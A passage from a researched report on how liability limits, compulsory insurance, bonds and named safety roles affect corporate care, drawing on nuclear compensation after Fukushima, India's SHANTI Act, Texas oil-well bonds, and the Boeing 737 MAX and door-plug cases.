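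By late 2025, evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion, according to the World Nuclear Association. That is over 90 times the security Tepco had to hold. At 150 yen to the dollar, it is about $73 billion, more than four times the total available under the American scheme. Evacuation is a foreseeable result of a reactor accident, so an operator deciding how much to spend on safety should expect to pay for it. This holds even if, as the Association argues, the government inflated the bill by keeping lightly contaminated areas empty, and fear of radiation rather than radiation itself caused much of the loss.

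Tepco could not have paid such a sum when victims needed it. The government created a body to finance the payments with special government bonds and contributions from every power company that owned a nuclear plant. It later raised the limit on state funding to ¥13.5 trillion. In 2022, Japan's Board of Audit reported that Tepco's repayments could take up to 42 years. The insurance pool that had covered Tepco also declined to renew its contract, and the company had to deposit ¥120 billion of its own money.

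Because Tepco's liability was exclusive, victims could not claim against the companies that had built the reactors, even if the design had contributed to the accident. For victims, the main disadvantage of channelling compared with joint and several liability is that they can turn only to the operator and, when its money runs out, to the state. The same weakness had already appeared on a small scale in 1999, after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura. Insurance covered ¥1 billion, and the operator's parent company, Sumitomo, paid the remaining ¥13.5 billion.

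### India's supplier clause

In its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, India made operators liable to victims but tried to keep suppliers responsible too. Section 17(b) let an operator that had paid compensation recover it from a supplier whose act had caused the accident, including by supplying equipment with "patent or latent defects" (quoted in South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*). According to Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025 Key Reforms and Liability Framework*, the operator had this right even if the supplier had never agreed to it in a contract.

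Suppliers and investors largely stayed away. ThePrint called the clause a big stumbling block for private companies. Another was a 1962 law that, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*, allowed only two state-owned companies to own and operate nuclear power plants. Because the operators were state-owned, the clause would have moved losses from the Indian state to private and often foreign firms, which helps to explain why both sides cared so much about it.

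In December 2025, India replaced both laws with the *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (Gazette of India, 2025), known as the SHANTI Act. Private companies may now apply to build and run reactors. Under section 16, an operator can recover from another party only if a written contract expressly allows it or if that party is an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage. These exceptions are almost the same as those in the Paris Convention. *SHANTI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the change for suppliers as perhaps the Act's most significant effect.

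The Act also limits what operators pay. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists the limits in the bill, which ran from about $11 million for the smallest reactors to $340 million for the largest. The central government is liable for damage beyond the operator's limit. It is also liable for accidents caused by terrorism or an exceptional natural disaster, so an operator might owe nothing for an accident caused by a tsunami like the one at Fukushima.

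Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, wrote that the government had addressed long-standing demands for reform, though the title also describes the Act as diluting liability. Other critics were harsher. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objected that the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters that it assigns to officials, including a new claims commission. South First pointed out that India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party, which passed the new law, had in 2010 opposed attempts to weaken the supplier clause.

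It is too early to know whether suppliers will return. The Act takes effect on dates the government sets, and the government was still consulting on the detailed rules in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. *Back in Play*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American firms can now compete for Indian contracts, but renewable energy with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear power in most cases. If orders remain scarce, the supplier clause may have mattered less than its opponents claimed.

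The Indian experience is decent evidence that suppliers dislike open liability. It is little evidence of whether such liability would make them more careful, because suppliers that stay out of a market build no reactors there that could show the effect.

### Does channelling make suppliers careless?

Critics object that a supplier who will never pay for an accident has less reason to look for defects. Defenders reply that the operator will look for them instead, since it has to pay. It can inspect parts, reject poor ones, demand warranties and pay more for better designs. The World Nuclear Association adds that, unlike a car buyer, an operator is closely involved in a plant's construction for four or five years and then monitors every detail of its operation.

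This reply is partly convincing. An operator that buys thousands of valves can learn which makers are reliable, but it will find it much harder to detect a mistake in a reactor's basic design, which the manufacturer usually understands better. The operator could ask the manufacturer to accept liability by contract, as both the Paris Convention and the new Indian law allow. But if suppliers avoided India because the law gave operators a right to recover from them, they are unlikely to grant that right voluntarily.

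A limit on liability creates a second problem, because the operator will pay for quality only up to what it would lose itself. Suppose a major accident would do €20 billion of damage to the public and destroy a plant worth €5 billion. A better safety system would reduce the annual chance of this accident by 1 in 20,000.

| Who bears the loss | Loss in an accident | Yearly value of the safety system |
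|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | €25 billion | €1.25 million |
| Operator, liability limited to €700 million | €5.7 billion | €285,000 |
| Operator's liability alone | €700 million | €35,000 |

The operator has reason to buy the system at €200,000 a year, mostly to protect its own plant. At €600,000, the system is still well worth having, but neither the operator nor the supplier has a financial reason to install it. Insurance weakens the operator's incentive further unless the insurer charges less for safer plants. Abolishing the liability limit would strengthen the incentive only up to the value of the operator's assets, as Fukushima showed, so safety regulation has to provide the remaining incentive.

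Critics also call the limit a subsidy, since the public carries a risk that the operator would otherwise have to insure. The World Nuclear Association answers that the state is the insurer of last resort for every industry. It cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the American subsidy is probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. The association also reports that insurers have suggested providing a further $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour if the law defined nuclear damage more narrowly.

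For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, that would cost between $8 million and $16 million a year, many times the current premium for a single-reactor site, but it would add little to an electricity bill. The low price weakens the claim that the limit is a large subsidy to the industry. It also weakens the industry's case for needing a limit, at least for damage of that size. An accident as expensive as Fukushima would cost several times the extra cover.

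## Companies that cannot pay, and compulsory insurance

Tepco could keep paying evacuees only because the Japanese government financed it. Most companies that owe more than they own go bankrupt, and their shareholders lose only the value of their shares. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Its victims may go uncompensated, and the company has less reason to prevent accidents.

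### How a shortage of money weakens care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added this limit to the economic model of care. Suppose a company has assets A. Society still does best at the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)L, but a strictly liable company looks for the level that minimises

x + p(x) · min(A, L),

where min(A, L) is the smaller of its assets and the loss.

Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do 10 billion of damage, and a precaution costing 2 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 5 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth having. But a company with 1 billion in assets can lose no more than that. Halving the chance of that loss is worth only 0.5 million a year to the company, so it skips the precaution.

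A negligence rule works somewhat better here if the precaution counts as reasonable care, because taking the precaution then removes the company's liability instead of only halving its chance of having to pay.

| Company's assets | Yearly saving from the precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence | Does the company spend the 2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 million | 1 million | No |
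| 3 billion | 1.5 million | 3 million | Only under negligence |
| 5 billion | 2.5 million | 5 million | Yes |
| 10 billion | 5 million | 10 million | Yes |

A company therefore has reason to take this precaution if it has more than 4 billion under strict liability, or more than 2 billion under negligence, even if that isn't enough to pay for the whole accident.

Neither strict liability nor negligence stops a poor company from running a plant that should not exist. Even with the precaution, the plant imposes 5 million a year in expected harm. A strictly liable company with 1 billion in assets counts 0.5 million of that as a cost, and a company that takes the precaution under a negligence rule counts none. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

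The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the precaution, a fair premium for full cover would be 10 million a year. Only 1 million would protect the company's own assets, and the other 9 million would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a company indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, and that one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are large enough.

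### Keeping assets out of reach

A large company can also limit how much it has at stake by handing the dangerous stage of production to a separate firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) examined this tactic in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, for hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying, including this one. In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

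This evidence is indirect, because tougher liability changes costs and prices throughout an industry, which could attract small firms even if none of them planned to evade liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Alberini and Austin, casts some doubt on how widespread the evasion is. It compared American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleanup with states that did not, and found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, but only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that spills influence which law a state adopts. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

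There is better evidence on parent companies, which American law generally protects from their subsidiaries' debts. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries. Some federal appeals courts used to make the parent pay if it had been able to control the subsidiary, while others applied a narrower test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility directly. The ruling gave parents new protection where courts had applied the broader test and left their protection unchanged elsewhere.

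*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies. It compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different court regions. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also cut their pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modified equipment, by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from weaker precautions rather than higher production.

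The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The ruling reduced the assets at risk without changing the plants, so this is the most direct test of the judgment-proof problem among the studies described here. However, the study measured routine releases, and companies may respond differently to the risk of a rare disaster.

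### When an insurer can restore care

Compulsory insurance can give a company a financial reason to prevent harm it could not pay for itself. If the law makes the company with 1 billion in assets buy full cover, a fair premium is 10 million a year without the precaution and 5 million with it. Spending 2 million on the precaution then cuts the company's premium by 5 million.

Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken precautions. The insurer can inspect the plant and charge more if it is dangerous. It can also make cover conditional on safeguards, or refuse cover, which closes the business if the law forbids operating without insurance. Shavell expected insurers to do this well for equipment they can check cheaply, and badly for conduct such as how thoroughly a utility trains its operators.

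Compulsory cover may reduce care when the insurer cannot see how careful a company is. Suppose that better training for the night shift would halve the risk, at a cost of 0.3 million a year. An uninsured company with 1 billion in assets trains its staff because doing so saves it 0.5 million. Once it has full cover at a premium that does not depend on training, it saves nothing by training and stops. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that under partial cover, paying the premium also leaves the company with fewer assets of its own to lose.

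Shavell concluded that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may work better than requiring insurance. An asset requirement does not weaken the incentive to take care for companies that meet it, but it can exclude companies that ought to operate. In his earlier example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but the expected loss is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who could easily pay the expected loss. Compulsory insurance can also exclude useful companies that cannot afford the premium in advance, so the best level of required cover may be less than the full loss.

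### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations are a case where the insurer can see most of the risk. Federal regulations issued in 1988 gave owners of underground fuel tanks two main options, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per leak, or join a state programme with comparable cover. The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* contrasts Michigan, which chose compulsory private insurance, with Illinois and Indiana, where the state remained responsible for inspection and cleanup.

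Ordinary enforcement had worked badly for these small firms. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives two reasons. The firms could escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, and they could ignore safety rules because regulators lacked the staff to monitor them all.

Using 14 years of records from individual facilities, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that replacing a state programme with private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%. In one state, the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Insurers' prices gave owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

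Since both arrangements provided money for cleanup, the improvement must have come mainly from how private insurers priced the risk. A tank's age and construction are easy to check, and leaks are common enough for an insurer to learn which tanks are dangerous. An insurer of reactors or chemical plants has far fewer accidents to learn from. Private cover also left some questions about payment unsettled. The EPA (2011) studied whether tank insurance provided the financial assurance the agency had intended and identified several areas of concern.

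### Bonds for Texas oil wells

An oil well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater after production ends unless somebody seals it. Sealing a well usually costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. If the operator goes out of business first, the well becomes an orphan and the state may have to pay to seal it. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all operators to provide financial security, typically a bond, in which an insurer guarantees the state a fixed sum and charges the operator a premium.

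Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. The state regulator applied it from March 2002 as each operator's annual licence came up for renewal. Operators could not choose their renewal month, so he could compare the output of those that already had to hold a bond with the output of those not yet due to renew. Many small operators left the industry.

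| Operators by size | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of firms had annual revenues of less than about $27,000 in 2010 dollars, so one orphan well could cost more than a year's revenue. After the change, departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease, or by 33% excluding the largest fifth of firms. Output from the smaller four fifths fell by only about 5%.

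Some of this improvement came from a change in who was drilling. Insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Small drillers with the worst records left, and much of their production moved to larger firms that followed the rules. The public still benefits, but this does not show that the same company becomes more careful once it has to insure. Insurers may also have turned away some sound firms. An operator that no insurer will accept may have to deposit the whole bond in cash, which is expensive for a small business.

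Boomhower checked the results against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change, and found similar effects on departures and orphan wells. Well blowouts fell by 69% in the Texas data alone and by 51% relative to Louisiana. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the small firms the law was most likely to affect.

The bonds have since proved far too small. As of 2023, the *Blanket Bond* section of the Texas Natural Resources Code set them at $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells, $50,000 for one with more than ten but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Plugging ten wells could cost between $200,000 and $1.8 million. Other states have the same problem. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho and co-authors found that bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11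 of the 13 states they examined.

By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) put the figure at more than 11,000, with another 159,000 wells inactive. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) reported a record bill of $202 million for plugging and cleaning up the orphan wells.

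Sales of old wells help explain the backlog. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers across the United States between 1992 and 2023. Wells with little remaining value were especially likely to go to low-value firms. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. A seller can avoid cleanup costs this way as long as the buyer's bond covers only a small part of them.

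### Nuclear owners watching one another

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that an operator might be unable to pay for decontaminating its own site, so it began to require insurance for this too. The minimum was $1.06 billion per site in 2022, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs entirely to the plant owners it insures, so they share its losses and can receive dividends or lower premiums when it makes a profit.

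In 1979, the owners also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise poor training or sloppy maintenance more easily than an outsider. INPO grades each plant, and the mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The grades address the weakness Shavell identified by giving the insurer information about conduct that it would struggle to observe itself.

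In a blog essay, Reddy attributes INPO's creation partly to the owners' shared exposure to the Price-Anderson charge, but cites no evidence. The charge alone looks too small to explain much. If the fleet had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to trigger the full $158 million, the expected annual cost would be $158,000 per reactor, about a seventh of the average premium for a single-reactor site. Owners probably had more to fear from a public or political reaction that closed their own plants.

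INPO also resolves a volunteer's dilemma among the owners, since it takes on the job of confronting the worst-run plant and divides the cost among its members.

INPO's effect on safety is hard to establish because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after the same accident, and owners had a new financial reason to be careful, having just seen an expensive reactor ruined in a morning. Peer inspection plausibly helped, especially with training and management, but a fall in incidents after 1979 could also be due to these other changes.

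### Oil tankers after 1990

Shipping groups often place each vessel in a separate company, which may own little else. If the ship sinks, the company can lose its main asset just as claims arrive. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for cleanup and damage, usually up to a limit. The responsible party is the ship's owner, operator or bareboat charterer (a company that hires the ship without a crew). For larger ships, the responsible party must also show that it has insurance or other funds to meet that liability before the ship may use American waters.

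The drop in tanker spills is hard to credit to the Act's liability rules, because the Act also phased out single-hulled tankers. A second hull can keep the cargo in after a grounding even if the crew was careless. Large tanker spills had also been declining worldwide since the 1970s, well before the Act. A more convincing test would compare ships with the same type of hull under different liability rules, as the Texas and fuel tank studies compared similar operators under different financial requirements.

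## Named safety roles in aviation

Bonds and insurance give a company a financial reason to prevent accidents, but they don't specify who in the company is responsible for preventing them. Aviation authorities assign that responsibility to a chain of named people, from the executive who controls an airline's money to the pilot of each flight.

### The executive who controls the money

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, expects airlines, repair firms and aircraft makers to run a safety management system, a standing routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures worked. Under ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), each company must identify an accountable executive who answers for the system on its behalf. A note in the annex defines responsibilities as functions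 that can be delegated and accountabilities as obligations that cannot, so the executive can ask somebody else to review a hazard but must still answer for the result. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which applies from 26 November 2026, keeps the role.

American rules are more specific about the role's powers. Under eCFR's *Part 5 Safety Management Systems* (2025), the accountable executive must have final authority over the company's certified operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive also signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance regularly and directs action when it is substandard. European rules call this person the accountable manager. UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, the British copy of the European rule, gives the manager authority to ensure that the airline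 can finance all its activities and carry them out properly.

Under the aviation rules, the person accountable for safety also controls the budget, so whoever refuses to fund a safety measure is accountable for its absence. Suppose an airline needs 2 million a year for a second team of night inspectors. If the two roles were separate, the person accountable for safety could ask for the money, record the refusal and feel blameless, and the finance director who refused could say that safety was somebody else's job.

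The company chooses its own accountable executive, but in Europe the authority examines the choice. An airline applying for an operating certificate must name the executive. The *Nominated persons qualification review Checklist* (2026) from North Macedonia's CAA also covers the executive's position, qualifications and work experience, and how the airline ensures that it can finance its activities. In aircraft factories, the post may go to the chief executive or to a nominee with enough authority to do the job, according to the UK CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements*.

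Part 5 sets no personal penalty for an accountable executive whose safety system breaks down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine the company or withdraw its certificate, and the board can dismiss the executive, but none of these penalties is automatic. Because the role alone does not change the company's financial incentives, it works best against failures of coordination.

### Why the safety manager is an adviser

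Annex 19 makes a safety manager responsible for implementing and maintaining the safety management system, while the accountable executive remains accountable for it. In the American version, the executive must designate enough managers to coordinate the system, help identify hazards and monitor whether precautions work. These managers act on the executive's behalf and report back regularly.

A manager of one such system told Canada's parliament, "I'm not accountable for the safety", in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that every senior manager was accountable, including the operations manager, the maintenance manager and the chief executive, and that every employee had a duty to report.

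Companies have good reason not to make the safety manager accountable for accidents. A safety manager usually cannot ground a fleet, hire mechanics or rewrite the timetable. If this person were accountable, the managers who do have those powers could treat hazards as the safety department's problem. The safety manager would also have to judge the results of decisions he or she was answerable for, and would have less reason to report bad news. ICAO allows the safety manager to hold other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

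The Canadian answer is too broad. If accountability lies "at all levels of the corporation", as the same witness said, each level can again wait for another to act. The regulations avoid this by keeping one person accountable at the top and giving the managers below them defined areas. Part 5 also requires the company to identify which levels of management may decide to accept a risk. Otherwise, a hazard report can pass up through several offices without reaching anyone who believes the decision is theirs.

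### Heads of department

In Europe, an airline must nominate people to manage flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness (keeping aircraft fit to fly). They answer to the accountable manager. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects them to have five years of relevant experience, at least two of them in aviation. The head of flight operations should hold or have held a pilot's licence. If that licence is no longer current, the deputy should hold a current one.

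According to eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, a US airline normally needs a full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. Its manual must give their names, duties and authority. The airline appoints these managers, but it must tell the FAA within ten days if one of them changes or a post becomes vacant. The FAA may approve a different set of posts if the airline shows that it can operate just as safely.

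EASA's guidance includes details that stop a named post from becoming a formality. Under this guidance, airlines should give post-holders contracts with enough hours to do the work, and arrange for supervision to continue while a post-holder is away. A post-holder at one airline should not hold a post at another unless the authorities agree. Each post should normally belong to one person, but ground operations may be divided if each person's part is clear.

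Department heads control staff and procedures in their own areas and can delegate tasks to supervisors, but a large purchase may still depend on the accountable executive. A department head who loses their job after a serious failure may also struggle to get a key post at a new airline, because the FAA can refuse the airline a certificate if that person materially contributed to the revocation of another airline's certificate.

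Aviation regulators relax these requirements for the smallest companies. When one person does all the work, responsibility is not diffused, but nobody else can notice a mistake. EASA accepts a one-person airline in which the accountable manager fills every nominated post, but somebody independent must carry out the audits. Under the American rules, a business whose only pilot does all the safety-related work alone need not designate other safety managers, though the pilot must still be its accountable executive.

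### The mechanic's signature and the pilot's decision

The people lower in the chain have little or no budget, but they have the power to stop the aircraft. After maintenance, an airliner cannot return to service until an authorised person signs for it. The aviation authority licenses that person, and the employer decides which aircraft and work the person may sign for. Others can do much of the work, but they cannot sign in that person's place. For some critical jobs, American rules also require an inspection by somebody who did not do the work, so that mechanics are not the only check on their own mistakes.

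The signature is a statement about particular work on a particular aircraft. If it is false, the authority can suspend or revoke the signer's licence, and a deliberate falsehood can lead to prosecution. These personal sanctions are much more direct than anything in Part 5 for the accountable executive. They also tempt a company to blame the last person who signed, even if managers had understaffed the shift.

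The airline assigns a pilot in command to each flight, but the pilot's authority comes from the law. The pilot in command has the final say over how the aircraft is operated, may refuse to depart, and may break a flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilot in command remains responsible even when the co-pilot is flying. At US airlines, a dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for planning the flight and must also agree to its release. Either of them can stop a departure, and because both must approve it, the check doesn't rely on someone volunteering to object.

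A pilot who makes a serious mistake can lose a licence or a career, but the risk of dying in a crash is a stronger incentive to fly safely, and the accountable executive does not share that risk. The incentive helps only if the pilot has the relevant information, which the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed did not have.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. The FAA authorises a unit inside the company, whose members check on the agency's behalf that parts of a design meet the rules. This draws on the people who understand the aircraft best, and the FAA would need far more engineers to work without it. But the unit's members owe the government independent judgement, while the company that pays them wants its aircraft approved on time.

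Boeing equipped the MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface much further. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Before the first crash, pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

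The inquiries found that information about MCAS had not reached everyone who needed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the extension of MCAS to lower speeds, but key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not. An international panel of regulators had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete system. A reviewer could therefore approve one part without seeing how it combined with the others.

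In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. Several Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The case resembles the bystander experiments more closely than most industrial cases do, since several people had the same warning and could have passed it on. Unlike the bystanders, however, these employees worked for a company that wanted to avoid costly pilot training.

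Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA group that set training requirements. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His job had been to deal with the FAA about manuals and training. He had not designed MCAS and did not control the budget for changing it.

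The company's case lasted longer. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to postpone and eventually avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the United States. In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The government and Boeing made another agreement without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, although he did not think this served the public interest.

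Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes lost his job in December 2019. He later paid $1 million to settle a securities regulator's allegation that his statements after the first crash had misled investors, which he did not admit. The case did not cover his management of the design. Legal action over the crashes had by then produced one acquittal, a corporate settlement and this penalty, none of which established who should have made sure that one person understood the whole of MCAS.

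In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit and to extend safety management systems to aircraft makers, which the agency did in 2024. According to the eCFR, established manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply, including by identifying an accountable executive. They must also send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months.

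An accountable executive at Boeing could have ordered a second sensor or delayed the aircraft. Whether the post would have prevented the crashes depends on whether the 2012 warning would have reached that executive, which the title alone does not ensure. The regular reports from safety staff might have helped, but only if somebody had recognised the test as a hazard to the whole aircraft. In aircraft design, UK CAA's *AMC1 21.A.245(b) Resources* partly addresses that problem by calling for a single safety manager as the focal point when several people run the safety processes.

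### The missing record of the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory.

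Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a team could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record for this job, which would have required someone to refit the bolts and an inspector to check and sign for the work. Nobody created the record, so the factory's paperwork showed no work on the plug that needed inspection.

The missing signature therefore caused harm before anyone looked for someone to blame, because it removed the prompt that would have sent an inspector to the plug. A person could skip a step without leaving any sign of the omission, as under the Herald's standing orders. A safer factory system would detect the opened plug in some other way, such as a final physical check that does not depend on the removal record.

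The missing record also meant that nobody had vouched for the work. The NTSB interviewed factory staff after the accident but could not establish who had opened and closed the plug. Boeing's door team of about two dozen people provided plausible candidates, but membership does not show what any one member did. A licence or disciplinary sanction that depends on a signature cannot be applied to somebody who did not sign.

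Although no individual was named, in June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the removal process consistently. It also criticised the FAA's supervision. These findings shifted the question of responsibility to more senior people, who could have simplified the procedure or trained more staff. American production rules had already required manufacturers to name an accountable manager for production, so Boeing had a named person at the top but no one named for the job on the factory floor.

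In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the certification unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off an aircraft so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member believed it did not meet the standards. Named roles are supposed to produce refusals like the member's, but the pressure shows why a required signature is a weak safeguard unless the company protects employees who refuse to sign.

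### Do these roles prevent accidents?

There is no good estimate of how many accidents the accountable executive prevents. The inquiries into the MAX and the door plug show how particular gaps contributed to harm. But investigators study failures, so they rarely examine the flights on which a mechanic refused to sign or an executive paid for an extra inspection. They also cannot determine what would have happened under a different rule.

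Accident counts have the opposite problem, since there are too few accidents to compare. Suppose an airline industry averages two fatal accidents a year and a new safety post halves that rate, which would be a remarkable success. The table shows what a typical comparison would look like.

| Years of data before and after | Accidents before | Accidents after | Chance of a gap at least this large if the post did nothing |
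|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 1% |

After five years, researchers could not distinguish the halving from luck. After 20 years they could, but aircraft, training and air traffic control would also have changed by then. Detecting an improvement at a single airline is even harder. An airline that expects one fatal accident every 20 years has a 61% chance of going a decade without one. Halving the risk raises that chance to 78%, so a decade without a fatal accident is weak evidence of good management. The small-aircraft liability study could detect an 11% change because its sample had roughly 150 accidents a year.

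Other reforms arrived at about the same time as the named executive. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress passed a law that led to safety management systems at airlines, new limits on pilots' working hours, and much higher experience requirements for co-pilots. The FAA issued the safety management rule in 2015, and airlines had until 2018 to comply. The United States did not have another airline crash with dozens of deaths until January 2025, but that period began years before the rule, so the rule cannot explain all of it.

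Even a perfect comparison of airlines with and without safety management systems would not isolate the effect of naming an accountable person, because the systems also include hazard reviews, audits, staff training and confidential reporting. Charter operators that were already flying in 2024 have until May 2027 to adopt these systems, which airlines adopted earlier. Researchers could use the staggered deadlines to compare companies before and after they comply, much as Boomhower did with Texas oil operators. But charter companies can adopt the practices early, and they fly different aircraft on different routes from the airlines.

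Counting less serious events, such as unstable landings or maintenance errors, would provide more data. But a company that begins to take safety seriously may receive more reports because its staff have become more willing to make them, so its record could look worse as its flying becomes safer. Measures that don't depend on willingness to report, such as flight-recorder data or the time taken to fix a known defect, would be more informative. Improvement in these measures would be evidence of better precautions, but researchers would still have to infer how many deaths those precautions prevented.

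## Named roles in nuclear plants, on ships and on oil platforms

It is hard to tell from accident counts whether a named role works, so it helps to look at how each role is designed and what happened when it failed. Four tests are useful: whether one person has the final say on each decision, whether that person can stop the work, whether somebody has checked that the person is competent, and whether a warning can reach the top of the company without passing through the managers responsible for production.

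### The licence holder and the reactor operators

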